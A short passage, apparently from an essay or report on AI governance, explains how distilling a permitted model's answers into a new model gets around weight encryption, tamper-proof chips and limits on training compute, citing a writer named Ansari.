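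Distillation can get around the encryption of a model's weights, much as restreaming gets around the encryption of a pay-TV channel. A customer with permission to use the model collects its answers and trains another model on them. The new model may not be as good, but it runs on any chip. Neither a perfect key ladder nor a tamper-proof chip would prevent this, because the customer never needs to steal the weights. Ansari discusses distillation as a way around limits on training, because it can produce a comparable model with much less computation.
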